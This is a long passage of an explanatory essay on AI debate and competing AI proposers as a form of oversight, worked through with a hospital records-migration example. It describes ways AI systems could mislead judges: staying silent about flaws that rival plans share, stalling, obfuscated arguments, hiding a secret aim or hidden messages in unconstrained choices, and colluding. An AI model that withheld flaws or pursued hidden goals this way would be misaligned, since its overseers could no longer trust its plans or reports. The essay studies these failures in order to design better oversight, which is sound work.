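In words, the first debater can open with a statement x₁ such that, whatever the opponent replies (x₂), the first debater can answer with a further statement x₃, and so on, until the judge H answers yes to the question q.

Counting prime numbers is one example of a question with a fixed answer. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a million. She must also state how many lie below 500,000, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of these two figures must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob again picks the false part, and after about 20 rounds only one number is left. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and test whether that number is prime, yet Alice can win against a perfect opponent only if her first figure was true.

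Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach such a limit. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that this line of work ignores how a model would learn the correct answer. Plans raise a further difficulty because plan A can be worse than plan B without containing any false statements, whereas a false total always has a false part for Bob to find.

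### When the false answer wins

A false answer can win a debate even when the question has a fixed answer. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modelled debaters who each commit to an answer and then take turns revealing one fact at a time. The debaters cannot lie about the facts, and the judge updates correctly on them but hears only N from each side. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins. The true answer wins if it depends on at most N facts, because an honest debater can reveal all of them alone, but a false answer may win if the true one depends on more.

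Suppose the question is whether plan A's copying tool can read the records of all 20 hospital departments, and the correct answer is yes. The judge starts by giving each department's records a 50% chance of being readable, and has time to hear five facts from each side. The debater who answers yes shows that the tool can read five departments' records. The opponent presents five unrelated facts. Fifteen departments are still unexamined, so the judge puts the chance that the tool can read all the records at 1 in 2¹⁵, or 1 in 32,768, and the false answer wins.

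This judge draws no conclusion from the opponent's failure to name one unreadable department. A judge who demanded a counterexample, as in Lipman's damages case, would do much better. Kovařík and Carey think debate will probably depend on letting debaters make broad claims that an opponent can challenge.

In their model, a debater can also stall. System B might object that plan A shuts down the pharmacy's computers on Saturday, which seems like a fatal flaw until system A explains that the pharmacy has a separate machine. If each such objection takes one turn to raise and several to answer, the judge runs out of patience before hearing the case for plan A.

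Kovařík and Carey suggest detecting these failures by changing who speaks last. If the result changes a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. In their model, if the judge would end up at 30 per cent with one speaking order and 70 per cent with the other, the debate can produce an answer that is wrong by at least 20 points. This check needs no answer key, so the hospital could have its plans criticised in both orders.

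### Both plans may be good, or both bad

Suppose the head of IT gives plan A a 70 per cent chance of working and plan B 30 per cent. System B then reveals the untested backup, and the estimate for plan A drops to 10 per cent. Plan B's chance is still 30 per cent, though it would have risen to 90 per cent if the plans were rival answers to a yes-or-no question. The hospital should therefore think about keeping its old system. A rule that forces a choice between the two plans would reward system B for an accurate criticism but leave the hospital with a plan that will probably fail.

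If both plans would work, trivial complaints may decide the contest, because they are the only true criticisms available. If both plans have the same defect, both proposers may prefer not to mention it.

A contest between plans can sometimes be turned into a question with a fixed answer. In the holiday example of Irving and colleagues, Alice names a destination and Bob may name a better one. If the judge can rank any two destinations correctly, and Bob can always find a better one when it exists, Alice can win only by naming the best. The debate is then about whether any destination beats Alice's, which has a fixed answer. In the hospital case, system B would have to see plan A before writing its own, and win by improving on plan A rather than by finding fault with it. The hospital would also need a head of IT who can compare any two plans reliably, and it did not have one.

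### The weight of a flaw depends on the judge

Two judges can agree on every fact and still choose different plans, without either making a mistake that further debate could correct. Suppose plan A has a 5 per cent chance of shutting down the wards' computers for two days, and plan B avoids this risk but costs $400,000 more. A finance director who would pay $5 million to prevent such a shutdown values the risk at $250,000 and prefers plan A. A head of nursing who would pay $20 million values it at $1 million and prefers plan B.

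System B gains by revealing the risk only if the judge resembles the head of nursing. A proposer trained on one judge's verdicts will therefore learn which flaws that judge objects to, and may not look for flaws that matter more to the patients. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a paper on the rules of AI debate, acknowledges that many tasks people want done are described in subjective or fuzzy terms, so some human judgement is unavoidable.

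Sometimes the judge cannot rank the options. Irving and colleagues let a debater argue that Alaska and Bali are too dissimilar to compare, and advise the judge to reward this argument if the opponent cannot rebut it. The opponent could rebut it by naming an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. But a debater might always win by claiming that the question is too hard, which would make the debate useless.

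Even a judge with settled priorities may not hear enough to apply them. In Kovařík and Carey's model, when arguments are independent pros and cons, speaking order doesn't matter and each debater does best by presenting its strongest arguments. The judge's error equals the difference in total weight between the arguments the two sides had to leave out. For example, if plan A has ten benefits worth 2 points each and two drawbacks worth 7 points each, its benefits outweigh its drawbacks by 20 points to 14. But if each side has time for only three arguments, the judge hears benefits worth 6 points and drawbacks worth 14, and rejects the plan.

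### Criticism can improve the rival's plan

In debate as Irving and colleagues describe it, a debater who changes its answer loses. If Alice hears Bob's case for Bali and switches from Alaska to Hawaii, the judge should side with Bob. The rule makes sense if the aim is to test the first answer, but the hospital wants a working records system. If system A responds to criticism by scheduling a trial restore, the plan improves.

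System B may then regret having spoken. Suppose it wins 50 per cent of the time if it stays silent and 85 per cent if it exposes the flaw and system A cannot fix it. If system A does fix it, plan A becomes stronger and system B wins only 40 per cent of the time. With a probability r of a successful repair, exposing the flaw gives system B a chance of

85(1 − r) + 40r = 85 − 45r

per cent. This is better than silence only if r is below about 78 per cent. So system B has good reason to expose flaws that are hard to fix, and to keep quiet about those that system A could fix in an afternoon. Alternatively, it may wait until just before the deadline, when system A has no time left.

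The hospital could forbid changes until the judge has decided and then require the winner to fix every confirmed flaw. But a sensible head of IT would give little weight to a flaw that the winner is going to fix anyway, so system B would still gain little by naming it. Under either rule, the incentive to point out flaws is weakest for those that are easy to fix, although a timely warning about them would do the most good for the least effort.

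### Nobody carries out the rejected plan

The researchers can check both answers after a debate about a mathematics problem, but the hospital carries out only one of the competing plans. If system B falsely predicts that plan A will cause medication errors and the head of IT believes it, the hospital never carries out plan A and nobody learns that the prediction was false. The hospital could find out only if the head of IT disbelieved the prediction and chose plan A.

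This difficulty affects predictions about what would happen if the hospital carried out the plan, but not every criticism. For example, the hospital can check whether anyone has tested the backup, whichever plan it prefers.

In a decision market, people forecast the results of several possible actions, and the forecasts determine which one is taken. Researchers have found that even an impartial forecaster in such a market may have reason to lie. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that standard rewards for accuracy do not produce honest reports here, because the decision-maker sees the outcome of only one action.

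Suppose an outside expert believes that plan A has a 60 per cent chance of working and plan B 10 per cent. The hospital will carry out the plan with the higher forecast and then fine the expert in proportion to the squared error, (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the expert is honest, the hospital picks plan A, and the expert's average fine is 0.24. If the expert instead gives plan A only a 5 per cent chance, the hospital picks plan B, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the average fine falls to 0.09. The expert pays less by steering the hospital to the worse plan, and isn't fined for the false forecast about plan A because that plan is never carried out.

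*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) makes the same point about any rule that always selects the action with the best forecast. According to *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026), the rules that keep forecasts honest are those that give every option some chance of selection. The hospital might carry out the plan with the lower forecast 5 per cent of the time, multiplying the fine by 20 when it does and raising it slightly the rest of the time. Each forecast would then count in full on average, so the expert would do best to be honest about both.

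A hospital is unlikely to let a lottery choose the plan it considers worse, even one time in twenty. It could more easily try both plans in one department, which would test some of the predictions about each.

A rival proposer has a stronger motive to mislead than this expert, because it cares which plan wins. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) gives the example of an expert who misreports the demand for certain products so that her company's research decisions favour her division. The paper proposes rewards that would keep such an expert honest, but they also depend on comparing a forecast with what happens.

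### Plans depend on luck

Carrying out a plan does not settle whether it was a good one. A plan with a 90 per cent chance of success can still fail, and if plan A fails, system B's accusations will look justified whether or not they were.

Chance also weakens the halving method that works for prime numbers. That method can check a long simulation if every step follows strictly from the one before. Alice states the simulation's state at the midpoint and at the end, Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step. Irving and colleagues point out that this fails if each step involves chance, because Alice can choose the random outcomes.

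Suppose system A describes the weekend switch hour by hour, with everything going well in all 48 hours. If each hour has a 90 per cent chance of going well, independently of the others, no single hour in the story is implausible. But the chance that all 48 go well is 0.9⁴⁸, or about 0.6 per cent. System B cannot point to a wrong step. It could object in this case that 48 good hours out of 48 are too many, but Irving and colleagues doubt that a misleading story always contains such a sign.

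System B could also tell an equally plausible story in which the copy fails. This would show that one story is not enough to decide the question, but system B could use the same tactic against a reasonable forecast. Irving and colleagues left open how to debate such cases.

### Choices that no critic can call a mistake

A plan includes many choices that the task leaves open and the judge has no preference about, such as which of several equally good suppliers to use or which department to move first. A proposer with its own aim could use these free parameters to pursue it. If four suppliers are equally good and system A picks the same one for every hospital it advises, each plan is sound and system B has no error to report. But that supplier may end up with access to all of those hospitals' records.

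*Unexploitable search* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes an AI system that earns close to the highest possible visible reward and uses the remaining freedom to pursue a secret one. It might also use its choices to pass on hidden information. Rewarding the system for randomness may not prevent this, because it could vary harmless details, such as variable names in a program, and leave the choices that matter unchanged.

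The researchers propose a zero-sum game instead. In the supplier example, it would go like this:

1. Bob secretly picks a rule that labels some plans "evil" and accepts the others. The label need not have anything to do with real harm. For instance, the rule may accept only plans that use the second supplier.
2. Alice writes a plan without knowing the rule.
3. If the rule accepts her plan, Alice wins.
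4. If the rule labels it evil, Bob tries to write a plan that scores about as well and that the rule accepts. Bob wins if he succeeds.

If Alice always uses the first supplier, Bob can pick a rule that accepts only the second, and he wins every time. Her best strategy is to choose among the four suppliers at random, which wins one time in four. If the first supplier were better, Bob could not match her score with another supplier, so she could keep using it. Bob therefore only has to show that Alice could have done as well without the supplier she chose, and never has to explain what is wrong with it.

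To turn this into a safety guarantee, the researchers assume that every bad plan has a good plan near it with a similar visible score. Then, if Alice chooses evenly among all the high-scoring plans, at least half of her plans will be good. They acknowledge that, with unlimited computing power, the game only leads to the same result as rewarding randomness. They hope the game would work better in practice if Bob's rules came from short written descriptions, which can express "uses the first supplier" but not an arbitrary renaming of variables.

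In the comments, one critic objected that Bob would also have a reason to use the opposite of a sensible rule. If Alice always wrote secure plans, Bob could pick a rule that labels secure plans evil, so she would have to write insecure ones about half the time. The critic saw no way to reduce that to almost never.

In reply, one of the researchers said the game might stop Alice from making many choices that all serve the same hidden aim. If an attack required ten security settings to be weak at once, and each was weak at random half the time, it would be possible only one time in 1,024. But ruling out every harmful choice would need a much stronger assumption, which the researcher doubted would hold for hidden weaknesses in code. The game is therefore a poor fit for a single hospital, where one weak setting could expose every record, but it might suit a developer whose system writes thousands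 of plans. The researchers also warn that Alice and Bob could collude if they shared a hidden aim.

The critic preferred having people continue the AI system's partly written answers and penalising the system for departing from what a person would probably have written. The researcher replied that this would limit the system to roughly human ability and require a steady supply of capable people. One comment mentioned some early experiments on the topic, but neither side cited a direct comparison of the two methods. The researcher suggested training a model to write code with security weaknesses, then testing whether the game brought their rate back to normal.

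The researchers' main example was an AI system that gives sound advice on which experiments to run but keeps quiet about something the humans have overlooked. The critic answered that this is simply poor performance, since a second answer that mentioned it would win a comparison if the judge could recognise its importance. Rivalry can therefore expose such omissions, but it helps much less when a plan does well on everything the judge can assess and also serves another purpose.

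Critics also have some choice in what they say. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debate can reach the correct verdict through accurate statements and still leave the debaters free to choose what else they convey. If plan A has six real flaws and any one of them would persuade the head of IT to reject it, system B can pick the one that also makes a particular supplier look unreliable.

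### What the experiments cover

The best-known experiments used questions with fixed answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), language models debated questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could quote the story, and a tool confirmed that each quotation was genuine. Human judges, choosing between two answers, were right 88 per cent of the time with debate, 60 per cent with no help and 78 per cent with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. For AI judges, the figures were 76, 48 and 54 per cent. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate when the consultants were.

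Khan and colleagues used only questions that earlier readers had all answered correctly and considered unambiguous. This was a sensible way to measure accuracy, but it excluded the disagreements over values that often arise when choosing a plan.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and images, again with two possible answers each. AI judges did better with debate than with consultancy on all nine. But compared with a judge who answered alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. On the other tasks, it helped little or not at all. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped some judges who could see the whole problem, so it can help even without a hidden text.

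In one part of the 2024 study, debaters defended the answers they would have chosen themselves, which is closer to proposers defending their own plans. Judges accepted wrong answers less often from these debaters than from an unopposed consultant, but they also accepted right answers a little less often.

Questions on controversial subjects can still have fixed answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical views to judge factual claims about COVID-19, and scored their judgements against the evidence. Debate again produced more accurate judgements than consultancy. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) instead used 145 subjective scenarios. These had no correct answers, so the study could measure how persuasive the debaters were but not whether the judge chose well.

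Research on open-ended work has mostly found substitutes for a right answer. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic reads free-form text and names one requirement that it probably fails, and an outside checker decides whether it does. Both the writer and the critic learn from the verdict. This turns criticism of an open-ended text into a series of yes-or-no questions. In the hospital example, a critic could earn its reward by pointing out that the plan lacks a restore test. But the method only works for requirements the checker can verify, so it doesn't help with trade-offs or distant consequences.

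*Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026) studies AI systems that criticise each other's scientific hypotheses. An AI judge records whether the system that proposed a hypothesis answered, conceded, partly addressed or ignored each of the critic's demands. The judge is instructed not to consider who is right, so a system could score well with a thorough but false reply.

Google's Co-Scientist compares open-ended proposals, but one ranking agent runs both sides of each debate (*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, 2025), so the debaters are not rival proposers that each gain from winning. Ma and colleagues told their debaters to compete for adoption, but nobody put the proposals into practice.

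*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence for debate as primarily theoretical. This understates the experiments on questions with fixed answers, but the survey is right that open-ended work by AI agents often lacks the labels needed to score it.

One way to obtain such labels is to carry out the plans. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) compared reviews of research ideas, some from language models and some from human experts, before and after the projects were done. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI-written ideas scored higher than the human ones on expected effectiveness beforehand (6.00 to 4.83). Afterwards they scored lower (4.13 to 4.78), although this second difference was not statistically significant when each idea counted as one data point. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that a method would work. Once they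 had results, they paid more attention to experimental design and found weaknesses they had overlooked.

The study had no rival critics, so it does not show whether competition would have exposed those weaknesses earlier. Researchers could test this by having proposers criticise each other's ideas, then carrying out both the winning and losing ones.

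## Flaws that all the competing plans share

Suppose that plans A and B both rely on the same untested backup if the switch goes wrong. System B has noticed this, and the head of IT could confirm it from the maintenance logs in an hour, but System B has no reason to mention it, since its own plan has the same flaw.

If the head of IT must choose one of the two plans, only the difference between them matters. A flaw that makes both plans worse by the same amount leaves that difference unchanged, so system B would gain nothing by explaining it. If the head of IT can also reject both plans, exposing the flaw hurts system B, because keeping the old records system looks better by comparison.

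A simple model of the judge shows the size of the effect. Let each option's chance of selection be proportional to e (about 2.718) raised to the value the head of IT sees in it. Plan B's chance is then

exp(v_B) / (exp(v_A) + exp(v_B) + exp(v_0)),

where exp(v) means e raised to the power v, v_A and v_B are the perceived values of the plans, and v_0 is the value of rejecting both. Suppose each plan seems to be worth 2, rejecting both is worth 0, and the flaw takes 2 off the value of any plan that has it.

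| What the head of IT learns | Plan A chosen | Plan B chosen | Both rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 46.8% | 46.8% | 6.3% |
| A flaw in plan A only | 10.7% | 78.7% | 10.7% |
| A flaw in both plans | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

System B's chance of being chosen rises by 32 percentage points if it exposes a flaw that only plan A has, and falls by 13.5 if it exposes one that both plans have. If the hospital had to choose one of the plans, each would have a 50 per cent chance both before and after the shared flaw was exposed. The right to reject both plans should protect the hospital when both are bad, but it also gives both proposers a reason to hide the flaws that would justify rejecting them.

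Giving each proposer half the prize after a rejection would remove this reason, but system B would still gain nothing by looking for the flaw or explaining it. Similarly, Gabaix and Laibson argue in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* that the price of printer ink and other such charges can stay hidden even in highly competitive markets, because no firm profits from pointing them out.

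### When a proposer gains by speaking

System B can benefit from exposing a shared flaw if it repairs its own plan first. It might add a trial restore to plan B and then point out that plan A has none, which would raise its chance of winning to 78.7 per cent. If the head of IT has not noticed the problem, the repair alone does not raise that chance, so system B has to expose the flaw to get credit for fixing it.

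This incentive weakens if system A can copy the repair. Once both plans include a trial restore, each is worth 2 again and system B is back at 46.8 per cent. If system A copies the repair in time with probability r, system B's chance of winning is

78.7 − 31.9r

per cent. If finding and designing the repair takes effort worth 10 points, it pays only when r is below about 69 per cent. System A could add a trial restore in one sentence, so r would be close to 1 unless the rules froze the plans before the criticism began. Copying is good for the hospital, which gets two better plans, but it makes system B less likely to start the process.

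A proposer may also expose a shared flaw if it does less damage to its own plan. Plan B moves one department at a time, so it might lose only one department's recent records if the backup failed. If the head of IT has to choose one of the plans, system B gains from any difference in its favour. If the head of IT can reject them all, the difference has to be large enough to make up for the old system's greater appeal once the flaw is known. In that case, if the flaw takes 2 off plan A's value, system B gains only if it takes less than about 1.4 off plan B's.

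A newcomer with a different approach has the strongest reason to expose a flaw that the other plans share. Suppose AI system C proposes running the old and new systems side by side. Its plan needs no backup, but costs so much that it seems to be worth only 1. Against plans A and B, it has a 15 per cent chance of winning, which rises to 48 per cent if C exposes the flaw in both. It would also be harder for A and B to copy C's whole approach than to copy a trial restore.

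### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

A newcomer like system C is useful only if it doesn't make the same mistake as the others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, the rate was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if models picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, it was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent at random. Having the same developer raised the rate by only 2 to 7 percentage points. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they had different developers and architectures.

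Random picking is a low bar, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure, which also takes account of how confident each model was:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer from its own stated probabilities. Expected agreement is the same probability for two unrelated models of the same accuracy. If each model puts 70 per cent on the right answer out of four, on average, and spreads the rest evenly, they should agree 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 52 per cent of the time. If they actually agree 76 per cent of the time, κ is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. Among 130 models, κ between models from different developers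 rose with their accuracy.

The same study found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. A judge built on a model similar to the proposers' may therefore miss the same flaw they do. Kim and colleagues describe how, on exam questions, a judge marks a wrong answer as right because it would have given the same answer.

Newer models show the same pattern. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

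n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine models were worth 2.2. A third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Correlations between leading models from different companies averaged 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. Errors may be even more correlated in forecasting, which every plan depends on. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini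 on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

Different models' errors are not always strongly correlated. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports that the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks were almost uncorrelated, at 0.12, although a group of other models had an average correlation of 0.90.

The correlation may instead come from question difficulty, since even unrelated models will both fail on hard questions and succeed on easy ones. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, adjusted for difficulty, the excess correlation on both leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, a question about it looks hard because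 they all fail it, and the adjustment removes the correlation that the blind spot caused. Jo and colleagues say they cannot tell whether difficulty or shared blind spots are the right explanation.

When all of a hospital's proposers have missed the backup, the cause doesn't change the result, but it does change the remedy. If the models failed because they were trained on similar data, a system with a different background might detect the flaw. If the flaw is hard to spot, the hospital needs a better critic or more time.

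Most of this evidence comes from questions with a few fixed answers, whereas plans can differ in countless ways. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that 25 models gave similar answers to open-ended requests. For example, a large share of their metaphors about time called it a river. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the answers also included many different, less common metaphors, and that answers to the same request will be somewhat alike anyway. It leaves open whether the effect is real.

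A study of shopping advice may be closer to the case of plans. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic recommended different brands but tended to leave out the same ones. Plans A and B could likewise look very different and both omit the trial restore, so a head of IT cannot assume that plans that look different have different flaws.

Correlated errors also weaken the incentive to criticise. Suppose each plan has a particular flaw with probability p, and the correlation between the two plans is ρ. When plan A has the flaw, plan B has it too with probability

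p + ρ(1 − p).

If p is 20 per cent and the plans are independent, system B's plan shares the flaw 20 per cent of the time, and system B has a clear reason to expose it the other 80 per cent. With the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured, those figures become 65 and 35 per cent. They are only an illustration, because that correlation comes from judging responses rather than writing plans.

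### Not seeing a flaw and not mentioning it

If no proposer mentions the backup, the head of IT can't tell whether they all missed it or all noticed and kept quiet. The studies of correlated errors measure only how often systems miss the same things. The argument that proposers would keep quiet deliberately is based on their incentives, and a system trained to win might learn to keep quiet without working out why that helps it win.

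The hospital could find out by asking system B to review plan A outside the contest, with nothing at stake. If system B points out the problem with the backup there but not in the contest, the reward is probably why it kept quiet. If it doesn't point out the problem in either review, it probably hasn't seen it, although a system that learned to keep quiet in contests might also keep quiet outside them.

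Such a review has to identify the right flaw. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), models reviewed flawed claims one at a time. One of the researchers read 100 of the reviews and found that all raised some objection, but 56 missed the actual flaw. A proposer that has overlooked the backup may therefore produce a page of criticism that the head of IT could mistake for a thorough check.

Discussion between the systems can also turn one system's mistake into a shared one. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups of three agents answered questions and then debated them. The debate consistently increased the share of questions on which all three gave the same wrong answer. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) examined 100 failed debates and attributed 65 per cent of the errors to agents reinforcing each other's false assumptions. The hospital should therefore collect the plans and the first round of criticism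 before any system reads what the others wrote.

### Proposers of different origin

The figures from Kim and colleagues and from Hossain and colleagues suggest that inviting proposers from different developers does less to remedy a common blind spot than one might expect. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives likely reasons: different developers' models often learn from overlapping data, share an architecture and go through similar training.

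Hossain and colleagues found much lower correlations, averaging 0.07, between leading models and weaker open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. But the weaker models were right only 66 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for the leading ones. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that when a leading model chose the wrong response, a weaker one chose the right response only about 57 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out more generally, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, that a variety of models is more informative than a single model if the single model is no better than each of the others.

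A weak critic may still be useful, because it does not need to outvote anyone. If it mentions the backup once, the head of IT can check the logs.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that contained 150 planted errors. According to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 43 per cent of the errors, while one such review and one by GPT-5.4 found 57 per cent. That was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the benefit may have come from a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also could not verify the records of the same-model reviews. Planted errors are a poor test of blind spots because they did not result from the writer failing to see a problem.

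Using a different developer's system solves the incentive problem only if that system also writes a different plan. Rewarding proposers for being different may not produce one. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), people did far better than language models at games that rewarded players for making different choices from one another. The hospital could instead specify the difference, by asking one proposer for a plan that never relies on restoring the old system.

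### An advocate for doing nothing

The hospital could also add a system D that earns its reward only when the head of IT rejects every plan. In the earlier example, exposing a flaw in plan A alone raises the chance of rejection from 6.3 to 10.7 per cent, while exposing a flaw in both plans raises it to 33.3 per cent. System D therefore gains about six times as much from exposing the shared flaw, and has good reason to look for flaws that the plans have in common.

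Doing nothing then becomes a plan like any other, and system D should have to write it down. It might propose keeping the old records system for another year, with a budget for repairs. Systems A and B can attack this proposal, for example by showing that the manufacturer will stop fixing security faults in the spring. If, once the shared flaw has been exposed, this attack takes 2 off the value of the old system, A and B's chances each rise from 33.3 back to 46.8 per cent.

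Like any rival, system D wants the head of IT to reject good plans as well as bad ones, so its uncheckable accusations deserve no more trust than system B's. It also has no reason to mention a flaw that doing nothing shares. For example, the old records system may need the same backup after an ordinary breakdown. If the missing test lowers the value of all three options by 2, their chances of being chosen don't change, and system D, like the others, doesn't mention the backup.

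### A critic without a plan

An outside critic rewarded for finding flaws has no reason to hide one that affects every option, including the old system. But it may miss the same flaws the proposers missed. If the hospital uses another copy of system A as the critic, that copy may overlook the backup for the same reason system A did.

A rival compares plans to find where they differ, so nobody in the contest has the job of listing what they all assume. The hospital can make better use of the critic by having it first read only the task and list what might go wrong, then check every plan against that list. An entry such as "the copy fails and the old system will not restart" would lead the critic to check the backup even if no plan mentioned that possibility.

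## Flaws spread too thinly across a long plan to point at

The untested backup is easy to point at once somebody has noticed it, but some plans are likely to fail even though no single step looks wrong. Suppose plan A has 200 steps that all have to work, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others. The plan then succeeds with probability 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and fails about 63 per cent of the time. System B would be right to warn the head of IT that the plan will probably fail, but if it predicts that any particular step will fail, it will be wrong 99.5 per cent of the time.

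Penalties for false accusations make a specific warning even less attractive. If system B gains g when a predicted failure proves real and loses k when it does not, naming a step is worthwhile only if k is less than 1/199 of g. Almost any penalty large enough to deter lies would also deter this warning.

The decision can also depend on differences too small to see in a single step. If each step failed 0.1 per cent of the time instead of 0.5 per cent, the whole plan would fail only 18 per cent of the time. The head of IT might well accept that plan and reject the less reliable one, but nobody can tell by reading a step whether it is 99.5 or 99.9 per cent reliable.

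### Sound steps that make an unsound plan

Two steps can each work alone but fail together. Plan A's copying tool might write dates with the day first, while the pharmacy's import program expects the month first. Each program would pass its own test. System B could point out this flaw if it found it, but a 200-step plan has 19,900 pairs of steps to check, and some mismatches involve three or more steps.

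Small optimistic assumptions can also add up. Suppose plan A allows 48 hours for a series of tasks that will each take 10 per cent longer than planned. No single estimate looks unreasonable, but the work takes almost 53 hours and the wards open on Monday without their records. Errors in both directions would partly cancel out, but a proposer that wants its plan selected has a reason to make all its estimates slightly too low. A critic can still make a precise objection by comparing the total with how long similar work has taken before.

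Other risks arise only when parts of the plan interact. The weekend copy may fill the hospital's network, which is harmless unless the wards need the same network to print emergency paper charts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes similar chains in software written by AI agents. Out-of-date information leads to a plausible but wrong plan, another agent carries it out faithfully, and an adequate check catches the problem late. Blaming one agent may be a mistake in such cases. When the evidence cannot distinguish between several plausible causes, the book recommends the verdict "unresolved".

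### A flaw that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In such an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but only a few of the argument's many steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

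*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a number that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and says that no interval contains one. The opponent knows that this is false for at least one interval but has to guess which. Whichever interval the opponent challenges, the dishonest debater divides it again, and the judge almost certainly ends up checking a number that really is not a factor. In the prime-counting debate described earlier, Bob could always pick the false half because the theory assumed a perfect opponent with unlimited computing power.

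Barnes and Christiano doubt that factoring itself would fool a judge, since the honest debater could explain why factors are so hard to find. The physics arguments worried them more because they had no similar feature for the honest debater to point out. To construct one, a debater repeatedly picks supporting claims that are probably true if the answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After many such picks, the debater either is defending a true answer or has collected enough false claims to support a false one.

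A judge sees much the same thing whether a long argument is sound or flawed. One side says that errors are unlikely enough to trust the argument, and the other says they are not. Any step the judge checks is correct if the argument is honest, and almost always correct if it isn't. In one honest argument that Barnes and Christiano laid out, the debaters had listed about 30 claims before the argument was half written. The most they disagreed about any single claim was whether it was roughly 100 or 96 per cent likely to be true. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable to expect.

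The rule of believing a specific claim unless the rival produces a counterexample fails when the rival could not have found a flaw even if one existed.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges may be able to rely on an argument only if it is small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold up unless it contains many. The same applies to plans. If only one of plan A's 200 steps is broken, a random check of 20 steps has a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If plan A fails only when at least 20 steps are broken, the same check has at least an 89 per cent chance of finding a broken step whenever the plan would fail.

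### Letting the critic doubt without pointing

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate in which the critic never has to locate the flaw. One AI system, the prover, defends an answer by splitting the question into parts. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true. Suppose the question is whether all 200 steps of plan A would work in a rehearsal, and the prover says yes. The debate would go like this:

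1. The estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes, say 40 per cent. The prover receives a small reward if a random draw with that probability matches its own answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimate is too low, too high or about right, and splits the question into parts.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the parts. These can express how the parts depend on each other, for example that exactly one of them is false.
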